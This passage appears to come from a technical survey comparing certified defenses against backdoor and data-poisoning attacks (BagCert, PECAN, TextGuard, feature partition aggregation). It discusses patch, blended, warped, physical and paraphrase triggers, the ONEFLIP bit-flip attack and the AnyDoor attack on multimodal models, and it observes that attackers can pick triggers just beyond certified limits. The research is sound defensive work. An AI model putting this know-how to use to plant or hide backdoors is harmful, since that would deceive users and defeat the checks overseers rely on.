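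| Defense | 5 by 5 square | 24 pixels, worst rectangle | 24 pixels, best rectangle | Covers poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing (2020) | 57.7% | 0% | 72.7% | No |
| BagCert (2021) | 60.0% | 43.1% | 60.2% | No |
| Patch IBP (2020) | 30.3% | – | – | No |
| Feature partition aggregation | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% | Yes |

Feature partition aggregation is only 1.5 points behind BagCert for the worst rectangle, but 19 points behind for the square. Unlike BagCert, it also covers the training data. These patch defenses are five or six years old, and newer ones may well do better, which would make the ceiling for patch triggers higher than this table shows.

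The strips could also replace the scattered pixels in feature partition aggregation. Eight strips of four columns would divide a CIFAR-10 image among eight models, and a fixed patch five pixels wide would reach only two of them. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the patterns from derandomized smoothing generally perform poorly for dividing features. The main object is often in the middle of a photograph, so a model that sees only the edge has little information for classifying the image.

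### Combining a patch defense with partition voting

Zhang and colleagues have already used PatchGuard++ as PECAN's certifier in their BadNets tests, which measured how often real attacks succeeded.

PECAN's counting rule shows roughly what such a combination could certify. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, and a patch certifier confirms the correct label for 30 of them and nothing for the other 20. The certificate then covers up to four added training images, or up to two altered ones.

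The figure of 30 out of 50 may be optimistic. BagCert certifies 60% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 square when it trains on the full dataset, but each of the 50 models would have only 1,000 training images. The certifier also succeeds more often on some photographs than on others. It might confirm nearly every model on an easy photograph, which could then have a radius close to the maximum of 24 added images, and hardly any on a difficult one, which would then have no certificate.

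This design would cover the BadNets case that feature partition aggregation leaves out. The attacker could relabel the poisoned images and move the patch. A direct comparison of certified accuracy on 3-by-3 and 5-by-5-pixel patches, for each number of poisoned images, would be more informative than another one-pixel test.

### Changes to the whole image or sentence

A blended trigger changes nearly every pixel, so pixel counts are useless against it. Euclidean length works better, but the 10% blend has a length of 5.5 if the pattern differs from the image by the full range everywhere. Covering that length with 1,000 models requires Gaussian noise with a sigma above 2.2 on the test image, even without poisoned training data. If the typical difference is 0.4, the length falls to 2.2 and the required sigma to about 0.9, which is still nearly the whole range from black to white.

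The training side is easier to handle because partition voting and DP-SGD count a poisoned image as one change, whether it contains a blend, a warp or a patch. A test-time certificate in a suitable unit is missing.

For a warp, that unit could be how far the pixels move. The defender could warp each test image randomly and vote over the results, as ordinary smoothing votes over noisy copies. Saxena and colleagues' theorem for partition voting applies to any random change to the test input if the defender can bound how well it hides the attacker's change. This bound is harder to get for warps than for added noise, because moving an image by a fraction of a pixel blurs it slightly. A random warp of an already warped image therefore doesn't exactly match any warp of the original.

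*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that certified defenses in general are not robust to attacks that use a different metric from the one certified. A defender who certifies a model against small warps would still need another proof for patches.

Physical objects are even harder to certify against. Abbasi and colleagues cite tests in which sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes worked as triggers, though their success depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality. If sunglasses cover 5% of a photograph, they still cover about 51 pixels after the defender shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. That is about four times the median certificate for CIFAR-10, and the sunglasses' position also changes from one photograph to the next.

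For triggers that rewrite a sentence, a useful distance measure would have to treat texts with the same meaning as close. TextGuard already ignores word order, but no simple rule ignores every change a paraphrase can make, and such a rule would discard grammar that a model may need.

### Triggers made for each input, and attacks without poisoned data

The Input-Aware Dynamic attack trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image. BagFlip and PECAN can cover such triggers if each one is small enough, but feature partition aggregation limits the total number of positions used across all triggers, and these triggers soon exceed that limit.

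Other attacks fall outside what a joint certificate covers. Abbasi and colleagues describe ONEFLIP, a 2025 attack that can plant a backdoor by changing a single bit of a deployed model. The attacker never touches the training data, so the poisoning budget is zero, but the certificate doesn't apply because the attacker has changed the model it describes.

AnyDoor attacks multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. It adds the same small perturbation to many images and needs no access to training, so it is the test-time case of the joint promise, with r = 0. A joint certificate could in principle cover it, but the certificates in the table are for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and a multimodal model may produce free text.

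### Are small certificates any use?

An operator worried about attackers using sunglasses as a trigger has little reason to use a certificate that covers only one-pixel triggers. Many of the joint certificates greatly reduce accuracy and take a lot of computing time, and an attacker who reads the same papers can choose a trigger just above the certified limit. This is often easy against image classifiers, because a blended or warped trigger can exceed the limit and still be hard to see.

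The proof gives only a minimum level of robustness. RAB resisted many more attacks than it could certify against, and PECAN stopped nearly all the BadNets attacks. Splitting the data or adding noise seems to make backdoors harder to plant even when the proof doesn't cover the attack.

This reply holds for the defenses but gives little support to the certificates. Beyond the certified size, partition voting or noise is only an empirical defense, and it competes with filters that may need fewer resources. PECAN's advantage over a simple filter on the malware attack nearly disappeared when abstention was disabled. The strong TextGuard results against real attacks came from a version without the guarantee. A new attack could also overcome either defense.

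Combining filters with certificates does not close the largest gap either. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many of the older filters and tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but work less well against triggers that depend on the input. Reusable patches are also the image triggers that certificates handle best, so the two defenses overlap where the defender is already best protected.

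Certified detection may help more. CBD checks whether a trained classifier contains a backdoor, and it guarantees detection for some attacks. It needs a small set of clean data, and its task is easier because it doesn't have to recover the correct answer. It might still detect a backdoor that is too strong for a joint certificate to cover.

Small certificates are most useful against attackers who can change few features. A malware author may be able to change only a few file features without breaking the program, and someone who controls one sensor can falsify only that sensor's readings. In these settings, a certificate that allows for three or four changed features can cover the whole attack. In a photograph, the same certificate covers changes to only a few pixels out of thousands, and most attackers can easily change more.
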